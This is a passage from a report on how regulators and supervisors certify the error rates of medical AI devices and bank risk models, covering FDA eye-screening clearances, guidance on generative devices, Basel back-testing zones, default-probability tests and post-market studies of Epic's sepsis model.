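Version 2.3 has the higher sensitivity but flagged two fewer people with the disease because it rejected more photographs, including some from patients with retinopathy. A comparison of two devices should therefore include the patients whose photographs either device rejected.

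The company used results from patients it had enrolled in 2017, and by the 2021 submission it had known for years how the old version performed on them. The comparison is fair only if nobody used those patients' photographs to design the new quality check. When the company changed the camera as well, it ran a new trial.

According to Innolitics, the older version's performance was the implicit acceptance criterion for version 2.3. A stricter approach is a non-inferiority test, in which the manufacturer fixes in advance how much worse the new device may be. Testing both devices on the same patients makes the test much more efficient, because patients on whom the devices agree don't affect the measured difference in performance.

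In an invented example, two devices examine 200 people with a disease. Both catch 168 of them, only the old device catches another 6, only the new one catches another 4, and both miss 22. The new device's sensitivity is one percentage point lower, with a standard error of

√(6 + 4 − (6 − 4)²/200)/200 = 1.6 points.

The new device is therefore at most 4.1 points worse, at 97.5% confidence, and it passes if the permitted loss is 5 points. If each device had examined a separate group of 200 and the two sensitivities had stayed the same, the upper bound on the loss would have been 7.7 points and the new device would have failed.

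The test certifies a difference between two devices, so its value to a patient depends on how good the old device is. If the old device has a certified sensitivity of at least 81.8% and the new one loses at most 4.1 points, the new device's sensitivity is only guaranteed to be at least 77.7%. If nobody has certified the old device's sensitivity, the comparison provides no limit on the new device's error rate.

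The 510(k) route can still involve absolute goals. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists goals of more than 82% sensitivity and more than 87% specificity for a rival to IDx-DR that the FDA cleared in 2022. In a study of 531 people, the program achieved 93.0% and 91.4%. If the confidence limits had to beat those goals, the goals were considerably stricter than the ones IDx-DR faced four years earlier. A category's standards can therefore rise as better products arrive, even though its regulation contains no numbers.

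### The statistical demands of the 2025 draft

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 describes the evidence the agency would like to see for AI devices in general. For a diagnostic device, the main evidence comes from the method used in the eye trial, in which the relevant end of a two-sided 95% interval has to be better than a performance goal. A point estimate alone is generally not enough, so an observed sensitivity of 87.2% would not by itself count as evidence that the true sensitivity is above 85%.

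The draft also says that goals should have a clinical justification, for example from published research or earlier studies, but it gives no numbers. This flexibility is reasonable, since missing a slow-growing lesion and missing a stroke have very different consequences. However, it leaves the manufacturer and the reviewers to negotiate how many errors are too many, which is the most important judgement.

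The draft recommends a comparator, which may be a clinician, an already validated device or the standard of care. The manufacturer should test it on the same patients as the new device, because otherwise one of them may have had easier cases. The eye trial had a reference standard but no such comparator. With one, it could have shown whether primary care patients would be better off with the program than with the examinations they were already getting.

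The tests a manufacturer has to run also depend on whether the software or a doctor makes the decision. The program's own error rate may be enough for an autonomous device, but the main evidence for software that helps a doctor interpret medical images is usually a reader study.

Under the draft, a study is expected to have full statistical power in a subgroup only if the manufacturer makes a claim about that group. Results for other subgroups may establish little. In the eye trial, Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity or specificity, but only 12 of the 819 people were Asian. Even if the program had made no errors on those 12, the 95% upper limit on its error rate for Asian patients would be 22%. A finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the program works equally well for everyone, and a buyer should check the size of each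 group before relying on that finding.

The draft also calls for a full account of every enrolled patient, which should expose discrepancies like the one over the 73 missing people. Where feasible, manufacturers should measure how much the output varies when they repeat a test on the same patient.

None of this is binding. The document is marked "not for implementation", and even final guidance would contain only recommendations, so manufacturers could comply with the law in other ways. Taylor reported that the FDA made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027 and invited comments on its priorities until 30 November.

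### What a buyer can learn from the public record

To check a certificate, a hospital needs the number of patients, the number of errors, the excluded cases and the performance goal. The records of the three eye clearances differ in how much of this they provide. The 2018 decision summary gives nearly all of it, including how many attempts each patient's photographs took. Its main weakness is that it presents 85% and 82.5% as the thresholds and omits the 75% and 77.5% that the confidence limits had to exceed. The journal article gives those figures.

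The summary for version 2.3 gives results and intervals for both versions, but it gives no numerical pass mark and does not describe the data the company used to develop the new version. The listing for AEYE-DS gives goals and results. Its developers published more in August 2026, almost four years after the clearance, when Dvey-Aharon and colleagues reported three trials with more than 1,200 patients.

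These are only three clearances, all for the same disease, so they can't show what is typical of the roughly 1,450 authorised devices. They suggest that a buyer should ask the manufacturer for the raw counts, because percentages alone don't show details such as version 2.3 flagging two fewer patients.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) assigns much of the review of devices to notified bodies, independent organisations that national authorities designate. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs their review. The regulation sets no general limit on error rates, but the manufacturer has to specify and justify the level of clinical evidence for its device. The EU's AI Act adds separate requirements.

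In Great Britain, approved bodies overseen by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency do similar work under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The regulations derive from older EU directives, which placed some diagnostic software in the lowest risk class and let its makers declare conformity themselves.

A statistician could therefore use the same trial and the same confidence limit in all three places. The three differ in who reviews the evidence and how much of it becomes public. The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions on moderate-risk devices such as the eye program. The EU regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class.

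### The FDA's proposals for generative devices

The FDA has little experience certifying systems that write their own answers. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative device, and MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. Innolitics counts one, a language-model function that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Innolitics describes that product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

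The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 rates the risk of each function by how independently the system acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A program that suggests a cream for poison ivy is low on both, while one that starts stroke treatment by itself is high on both. Riskier functions would need more evidence, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't specify how much each level of risk would need. The FDA states that the paper sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications.

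Testing would begin with benchmarking, which means running the finished product on large sets of prepared cases. Eglovitch reports that the FDA would evaluate the device that patients or doctors use, not the underlying language model. In certification terms, f is the whole product, including its instructions and safety filters. The paper lists ten elements to test, and developers would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. The examples of failures in the table are based on Innolitics' account.

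| Group | Element | A failure that testers could count |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Reassuring a patient who needs urgent care, or sending everyone to hospital |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Answering a question outside its purpose, or refusing one within it |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | Giving a confident answer based on outdated advice |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Overlooking a dangerous drug interaction |
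| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Giving the wrong dose for a patient's weight |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Using language the patient can't follow |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Changing the answer when someone rewords the question |
| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Making more mistakes with speakers of one dialect |
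| Agentic conduct | Carrying out tasks in several steps | Taking an irreversible action without asking a person |

Each element can have its own error rate and its own limit, which is more informative than a single exam score but requires more test cases. Suppose a developer must certify that a device's failure rate is at most 5% on each of the ten elements, and the true rate is 3% on each. With 630 cases per element, the device has an 80% chance of passing any given element but only about an 11% chance of passing all ten, if the results are independent. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% would take about 1,230 cases per element, or 12,300 in total.

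Independent organisations might maintain the test cases and run parts of the assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Shared tests would let reviewers compare products and prevent developers from choosing easy cases. But each time developers are tested on the same cases, the results reveal more about those cases. At an FDA advisory committee meeting, Dr Badano of the agency's device centre warned that benchmarking risks overfitting to particular data. The test cases may also have been in the language model's training data. The discussion paper suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which model developers could describe that data to the agency, though Innolitics notes that they have little incentive to do so.

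### How many patients are enough?

Clinical confirmation follows benchmarking. The paper lists five kinds, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The first three, described earlier, test the device on past patients' inputs, in shadow deployment and with actors. In the fourth, clinicians judge the device's answers in real cases, and in the fifth, researchers follow patients in a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

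The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case, so a device could reach patients based only on evidence from old records. That may be enough for a low-risk function. But when a device tells patients whether to go to hospital, old records don't show how patients respond to its answers, which affects whether they come to harm.

The paper leaves the sample size open and asks for advice on how to set it. It also says that acceptance criteria should be fixed in advance but, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doesn't explain how a developer should arrive at them. Lenz considers sample size and statistical analysis the main challenge in clinical confirmation. Choosing the acceptance criteria is the more basic problem, because the formulas in this reference give a sample size only once someone has chosen a permitted error rate.

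A developer who compares the device with a typical clinician still has to decide how much worse than the clinician the device may be. Suppose both fail on 5% of cases and the permitted difference is two percentage points. If their mistakes are independent, the developer needs about 1,470 cases, each handled by both, for an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence. If they mostly fail on the same cases, so that exactly one of them fails on only 4% of cases, about 620 are enough.

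Those figures treat the typical clinician as one person, but in practice the developer has to recruit several clinicians and take their median failure rate. If failure rates vary between clinicians with a standard deviation of three points, the median of ten clinicians is typically off by about 1.2 points. This error is more than half the permitted difference, and adding cases doesn't reduce it.

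Innolitics proposes that a language model grade most of the answers and clinicians grade a subsample, with sample sizes set as they are in current studies of sensitivity and specificity. This is workable with the corrections described earlier, although the savings depend on how well the model grades. Innolitics sells help with regulatory applications, so it has an interest in cheaper evidence.

The paper's most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before approval if the manufacturer monitors the device closely afterwards. In a certificate, more uncertainty means a higher upper limit on the error rate. An observed failure rate of 5% gives a limit of about 8% when measured on 200 conversations, and 6.3% when measured on 1,000. Innolitics favours the proposal because a study before approval covers only one version and one group of patients. Lenz notes that the FDA has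 offered similar arrangements for other devices but has been reluctant to agree to them in practice.

The FDA closed the consultation on 19 October 2026, and its priorities for fiscal 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI. But Covington warns that formal policy could take several months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

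## How bank supervisors test models against outcomes

A device regulator usually judges a product before it goes on sale, but a bank supervisor sees the same models year after year and can back-test them by comparing their forecasts with what later happened. The eye program gives a yes or a no, while most bank models give a probability, such as a 2% chance that a borrower will default within a year. If that borrower defaults, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because about two in every hundred such borrowers would be expected to default if the forecasts were accurate.

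Auditors check predicted probabilities by grouping borrowers with similar forecasts. A model is calibrated if about 2% of the borrowers with a 2% forecast default, about 5% of those with a 5% forecast, and so on. Misclassification matters when a bank decides whom to lend to, but calibration matters when it decides how much to charge and how much money to hold against losses. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million and loses 45% of a loan when the borrower defaults. Its expected loss is $0.9 million a year if 2% of borrowers default and $1.8 million if 4% do. If a model halves every probability, it still ranks borrowers in the same order, so its AUC doesn't change, and with a suitable cut-off it flags the same people, but the bank would set aside only half the money it needs. A model can be calibrated but useless for telling borrowers apart, for instance if it gives every applicant the average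 default rate.

An auditor can put a bound on the default rate of a single group of borrowers with the same binomial calculation used for an error rate, counting defaults instead of errors. But the burden of proof is different. The FDA expected the eye program's maker to show that the program's sensitivity was above a goal, whereas bank supervisors usually start from the bank's own forecast and object only if the outcomes contradict it. So when there is too little data, a good device fails the FDA's kind of test and a bad bank model passes the supervisors' kind.

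### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on testing models. Bankers call the old guidance SR 11-7 and the new guidance SR 26-2, after their Federal Reserve numbers.

Banks following SR 26-2 compare a model's outputs with real outcomes (outcomes analysis) and set their own thresholds. The Federal Reserve also mentions out-of-time tests and monitoring for changes in products, clients or markets that could make a model less accurate.

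The 2011 text, which the OCC (2011) developed jointly with the Federal Reserve, was more specific.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its changes and the data |
| Back-testing | Described in detail, generally with ranges or confidence intervals around the forecasts | Named as one possible form of outcomes analysis |
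| Tests on held-out data | Important, but no substitute for back-testing | Among the tests a developer may use |
| If outcomes stay outside the bank's own thresholds | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | The same steps "may be warranted" |

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that accompanied the old text, defines back-testing as a comparison of forecasts with outcomes over a period that the developers did not use, at a frequency that matches the forecast horizon. Testing a one-year forecast therefore requires a year of outcomes. Under the 2011 text, banks were expected to add early-warning measures for longer horizons soon after introducing a model, and to track how often staff overrode a model, since overrides that consistently improve the results suggest that the model needs revision.

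Ending the annual review is defensible, because reviewing a minor model every year can waste time that validators could spend on an important one. Removing the passage on confidence intervals is harder to defend, because a bank that forecasts 20 defaults and gets 26 needs an interval to judge whether the model is wrong or the year was unlucky.

The agencies also state that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A supervisor who finds an untested model therefore has to show that the bank's conduct is unsafe, which is harder than pointing to a missing back-test. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the guidance, also withdrew the agency's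 handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, so OCC examiners have fewer detailed documents to consult.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must therefore work out the controls on agents themselves. On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for its examiners that partly fills this gap. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. The OCC suggests classifying each use by the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

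Banks may also monitor average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A low average error rate is weak evidence about rare events, as with the rare questions to a medical chat system discussed earlier. The law firm adds that the framework creates no new expectations for banks, so it gives examiners no maximum error rate to enforce.

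### Counting bad days on the trading floor

Supervisors have a numerical test for models of trading losses. It comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets standards for countries to adopt in their own rules. Each day, the bank's model estimates value at risk (VaR), the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. The bank counts the exceptions over the past 250 trading days, about a year.

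The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2023, makes it difficult for a bank to avoid an exception by choosing how to measure its loss. The bank counts exceptions once using its actual profits and losses and once using those it would have had if it had held the previous evening's positions all day, then reports the larger count. A day with missing data also counts as an exception. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

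If the model is correct and the days are independent, the chance of staying in the green zone is

Σ C(250, i) 0.01ⁱ 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ⁱ = 89.2%, with the sum running from i = 0 to 4.

The table gives this chance and the equivalent chances for worse models, all derived from the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| True share of days with an exception | Green | Amber | Red |
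|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about one year in nine. Over ten separate years, it has a 68% chance of doing so at least once. A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have stays green in 44% of years. The Basel Committee describes the chance of wrongly accepting an inaccurate model in the green zone as small, which is true of the models in the last two rows but not of the model with twice as many exceptions. The Committee says it has an amber zone because no single cut-off protects accurate models while catching all the inaccurate ones.

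A green result is weak evidence that a model meets its required exception rate. Four exceptions in 250 days give a 95% upper limit of 3.6% on the rate. Even a year without exceptions gives a limit of 1.2%, so no result from a single year can certify the 1% the model is supposed to achieve. With 1,000 days of data, the amber zone would start at 15 exceptions under the Committee's method, and a model with a true rate of 2% would stay green only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 days cover four years, during which the bank will probably have changed its model.

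The penalty for exceptions is a higher capital requirement (capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses). The bank multiplies its model's risk measure by 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the model's VaR on 2% of days instead of the intended 1%. If profits and losses follow a bell curve, the 1% loss is 1.13 times the 2% loss, so correcting the model's VaR raises the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. The same calculation for ten exceptions gives 1.99. The Committee writes that concern about fat tails (extreme losses more common than a bell curve predicts) was important in choosing these increases. Yet the increases almost exactly match the bell-curve figures, so they include very little extra for fat tails.

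All these probabilities assume that exceptions are independent, but volatile days tend to cluster. If exceptions always came in pairs on consecutive days, a correct model would land in the red zone in about 0.9% of years instead of 0.03%. In their 2011 guidance, US supervisors asked banks to check for such clustering. The check is useful even when the total is in the green zone, because four exceptions in one week suggest that the model reacts too slowly to a change in the market.

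Individual trading desks face looser limits. A desk has to switch to the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators, if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A desk whose losses exceed its 99% VaR on 5% of days, five times as often as they should, would still meet the first limit in 52% of years. Desks also have to pass a separate test of whether the risk model's daily profits and losses resemble those from the bank's main pricing systems. The two series must have similar distributions and a rank correlation of at least 0.70, or above 0.80 for the green zone. This test can reveal an important source of risk missing from the model before a large loss does.

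### Which banks still use the trading test

The Committee's standard takes effect only when countries adopt it, and at the end of 2026 several had not settled their versions. US regulators proposed in March to make the standardised approach the default. Under the proposal, banks could use their own market-risk models only with approval, desk by desk (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). As of May, the proposal had no implementation deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). As of April, the UK was reviewing the US and EU proposals before finalising its own rules on internal models (Devasabai, *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*, 2026). The European Commission was still working on its final reforms on 3 December (Wilkes, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, 2026).

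Where banks have a choice, many avoid internal models. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reported that Bank of Montreal and UBS, both already under the new rules, chose the standardised approach. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reported that temporary relief in June did little to encourage the use of internal models in Europe. If this continues, the best-specified outcome test in banking will apply to fewer models. A bank on the standardised approach may still use a VaR model to manage its own risk, but the zones no longer affect its capital.

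### Testing a default probability

Many European banks also use their own estimates of default probability to calculate the capital they must hold against loans. The largest US banks may lose this option, because the March proposal would end internal-model approaches for credit risk (Orrick, 2026). They would still need default models to approve and price loans.

Suppose a bank puts 1,000 borrowers in a grade with a forecast default rate of 2% a year, so it expects 20 defaults. The binomial test gives the probability of at least as many defaults as the bank observed if the forecast were correct. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has them report a variant called the Jeffreys test. This test starts with the Jeffreys prior for the default rate, described in the earlier section on confidence limits, and updates it with the observed defaults. The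 p-value is the updated probability that the true default rate is at or below the forecast.

| Defaults among 1,000 borrowers | Binomial p-value | Jeffreys p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 21% | 18% |
| 28 | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| 30 | 2.1% | 1.6% |

At the 5% level, the Jeffreys test rejects the forecast at 28 or more defaults and the binomial test at 29 or more, so the choice between them rarely matters. Both tests detect only forecasts that are too low. A supervisor worried about bank failures has good reason to focus on those, but neither test protects a borrower who pays too much interest because a forecast is too high.

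The number of borrowers matters much more than the choice of test. In a grade with 50 borrowers and a 2% forecast, the binomial test rejects the forecast only if at least four borrowers default. If the true default rate is 4%, the test rejects the forecast only 14% of the time. A bank with many small grades could therefore understate its risk in most of them and still pass most of the tests. Testing the whole portfolio as well helps, because small underestimates in individual grades add up. A supervisor who searches through many grades for failures also needs the correction for multiple tests described earlier.

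The results also describe only people who got loans, because nobody sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Defaults that rise together

Both tests assume that borrowers default independently. In a recession, many lose their jobs or customers at the same time, so a correct forecast can look badly wrong in a single year.

A standard model gives each borrower i a score for financial health,

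√ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ,

where M is the state of the economy, shared by all borrowers, and εᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation ρ determines how much of a borrower's fate depends on the economy. A borrower defaults if the score falls below Φ⁻¹(PD), where PD is the default probability and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. In a large portfolio, the share of borrowers who default in a year with economy M is then

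Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ · M)/√(1 − ρ)].

For a PD of 2%, a ρ of 15% and a one-in-twenty bad year (M = −1.645), the formula gives a default rate of Φ[(−2.054 + 0.637)/0.922] = Φ(−1.537), or 6.2%. More than 6% of borrowers can therefore default in a single year even if the 2% forecast was correct. The Basel capital rules for loans use this model too, with ρ at 15% for home loans and 4% for credit cards.

| Correlation ρ | Highest default rate consistent with a 2% forecast, at the 5% level | Chance of rejecting the forecast if the true PD is 4% |
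|---|---|---|
| 0, with 1,000 borrowers | 2.8% | 97% |
| 4%, with a very large portfolio | 3.9% | 45% |
| 15%, with a very large portfolio | 6.2% | 19% |

With ρ at 15%, an auditor cannot learn much from a single year. Even with millions of loans, an auditor who allows for correlation will fail to reject a forecast that is half the true rate in about four years out of five. One who ignores correlation will reject correct models in many bad years and accept poor ones in good years.

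The same difficulty arose with hospitals in an earlier section, where adding images from the same sites hardly helped. The yearly default rate in this example has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, the same as it would for 41 independent borrowers. One year of a huge mortgage portfolio therefore contains about as much information about the long-run default rate as 41 unrelated loans. An average over ten independent years would still have a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 0.4 for 1,000 independent borrowers in one year. Recessions can last more than a year, so ten consecutive years are less informative than ten independent ones.

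The auditor should fix the correlation ρ before seeing the outcomes, because a higher value makes more bad years count as consistent with the model. The Jeffreys test ignores correlation, so a failure during a recession is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong. EU rules ask banks to base default probabilities on long-run averages of yearly default rates, and a correct long-run average will be lower than the default rate in a recession year. The bank can compare the grade's default rate with that of similar loans at other banks to see whether its borrowers did worse than the economy explains.

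### Portfolios with no defaults

Some portfolios have too few defaults to test in this way. A bank's loans to governments, other banks or very large companies may go years without a default, but a forecast of zero would be unreasonable. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (2005), Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche propose using an upper confidence limit as the estimate. They assume that the bank has ranked its grades correctly, so that borrowers in a better grade are no more likely to default than those in a worse one.

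Suppose 100 borrowers are in grade A (the best), 400 in B and 300 in C, and none defaults in a year. Taken alone, grade A's 100 borrowers give a 95% upper limit of 3.0%. But if grade A's default rate were really 3%, the rates in B and C would be at least 3% as well, and the bank would almost certainly have seen defaults among the 800. The highest rate for A that is consistent with the data is the one that all three grades could share, so the limit comes from all 800 borrowers:

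1 − 0.05^(1/800) = 0.37%.

For grade B, the same argument uses the 700 borrowers in B and C, and for grade C only its own 300.

| Grade | Borrowers used | Limit if defaults are independent | Limit if ρ is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.37% | 1.31% |
| B | 700 | 0.43% | 1.45% |
| C | 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% |

The last column uses the correlation model from the previous section. Its limits are about three times higher because a year without defaults may just mean that the economy did well. A bank that ignored this during a boom would conclude that its borrowers are far safer than the evidence shows.

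When data are scarce, this method gives a higher estimate, whereas the earlier tests become easier to pass. Its weakness is that the bank has to choose a confidence level. With independent defaults, grade A's limit is 0.37% at 95% confidence but 0.09% at 50%, and there is no way to tell from the data which level is right. The supervisor should therefore set the level, or at least agree to it before the bank calculates the limits. The method also assumes that the grades are ranked correctly, which the bank cannot check against outcomes if the portfolio has no defaults.

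### What supervisors elsewhere expect

The ECB revised its guide to internal models in July 2025 and added a section on machine learning. It expects a bank to be able to explain such a model adequately and to show that its performance justifies its complexity. The bank can test the gain in performance statistically by running a simpler model on the same borrowers and calculating a confidence limit for the difference. The ECB doesn't specify how large the gain has to be. The EU's AI Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

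In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. The regulator expects these banks to have their models independently validated and to monitor performance regularly against criteria the banks set. In Canada, the banking supervisor OSFI finalised guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks and explicitly includes AI. OSFI expects institutions to monitor models throughout their use and to decide beforehand what they will do if performance falls short.

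The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They cover generative AI and AI agents, which SR 26-2 excludes, and set expectations for testing before use and monitoring afterwards. As in the other three, the bank chooses the measure and its acceptable level according to the risk of each use.

This flexibility is justified in practice because a 5% error rate may be excellent for a fraud alert but disastrous for a payment. It also lets a bank choose thresholds so loose that its models never breach them. A supervisor can check for this by asking what default rate or error rate would have led the bank to withdraw the model, and how likely a poor model would be to reach that rate.

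### Estimating what transaction screening misses

Banks screen payments for signs of money laundering by giving each one a score and sending those above a threshold to investigators. The investigators' findings show how many of these payments were false alarms, but nobody looks at the payments below the threshold, so the number of missed cases is unknown. Banks can estimate that number by also sending investigators a random sample of the payments below the threshold.

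Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 payments in a month. Investigators review 5,000 alerts and find 500 suspicious payments. They also review 1,000 random payments from the 995,000 below the alert threshold and find nothing suspicious. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the payments below the threshold could be suspicious, which is about 2,980 payments. The system's sensitivity could therefore be as low as 500/3,480, or 14%, even though the sample contained no missed cases.

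Banks often concentrate the sample just below the threshold, where missed cases should be most common. In the same example, suppose 20,000 payments score just below the threshold and 975,000 score lower.

| Payments below the threshold | Reviewed | Suspicious | Upper limit on missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 just below | 1,000 | 10 | 338 |
| 975,000 further below | 3,000 | 0 | 973 |

Each limit has 95% confidence, so together they hold with at least 90% confidence. The limits add up to 1,311 missed cases, so the sensitivity is at least 28%. The sample near the threshold helps the bank decide whether to lower it, because reviewing all 20,000 payments there would probably find about 200 more suspicious ones. But most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring payments, which a sample near the threshold doesn't cover. To certify a sensitivity of at least 80% in this example,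 investigators would have to review about 23,800 random payments from below the threshold and find no suspicious ones.

The reference standard is the investigators' judgement of whether a payment looks suspicious enough to report. This standard is weak because the bank seldom learns whether the money was laundered. Investigators may also examine a payment less carefully if they know it scored low, so the bank should mix sampled payments with ordinary alerts and hide the scores.

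SR 26-2 replaced a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The new guidance doesn't count purely rule-based software as a model if it has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so a system that flags every cash deposit above a fixed amount may fall outside the guidance. Sampling below the threshold works equally well for such a system, because the calculation uses only the investigators' findings and the number of payments on each side of the threshold.

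## Measured performance after approval, and how it is monitored

Supervisors can check a bank's default forecasts every year because the bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. Hospitals often never learn which patients a diagnostic program wrongly cleared, so much of the evidence on how these programs perform in use comes from occasional studies. Those studies have found some systems to be much worse than their makers reported and others about as good as reported.

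### A sepsis model that fell short

Epic, which makes the record-keeping software in many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic sold it without FDA authorisation, so hospitals had to rely on the company's own figures, which put the AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), reports an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

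Either a population shift or a faulty original test could explain such a gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list three possible causes: the model used antibiotics as an input, the labels were not clinical, and the model didn't generalise well to other hospitals. The first two are faults in the design and testing. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order as an input is partly repeating the doctor's judgement. That would inflate the AUC at any hospital, including those where Epic tested the model.

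The model's performance also varies by hospital. Outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, but those studies used different methods. Wong and colleagues ran the same model at four health systems with a single definition of sepsis and still got AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. A test at only the best-performing system would have appeared to confirm the company's original claim.

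### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022 that each hospital can retrain on its own records. The company's tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at the same four health systems, using scores the model produced in everyday operation. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
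|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The results supported the company's claim, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. But even at a threshold where the model missed 40% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of alerts were false, depending on the site. The excluded patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the model's predictions, but a hospital still has to find those patients some other way.

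The higher AUCs may partly reflect patients who were easier to classify. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all visits lasted about five hours or less, and a model can easily tell someone with a sprained ankle from someone with sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a similar pattern at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. The AUC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home from that department.

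A product can stay in use after bad results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations still used Epic's first version, and 95 used the second.

### Eye screening in routine clinics

Eye screening software has a mixed record too. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (2021) tested seven programs on retinal photographs from 23,724 US veterans. The programs' sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%. The study doesn't identify which program got which result, so a hospital could not use it to choose between them.

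A Google program did better in Thailand, after early problems with image quality. Beede and colleagues (2020) reported that it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images from Thai clinics, where nurses often took photographs in poor light. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in the national screening programme. For sight-threatening disease, the program had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the retina specialists who reviewed the same patients.

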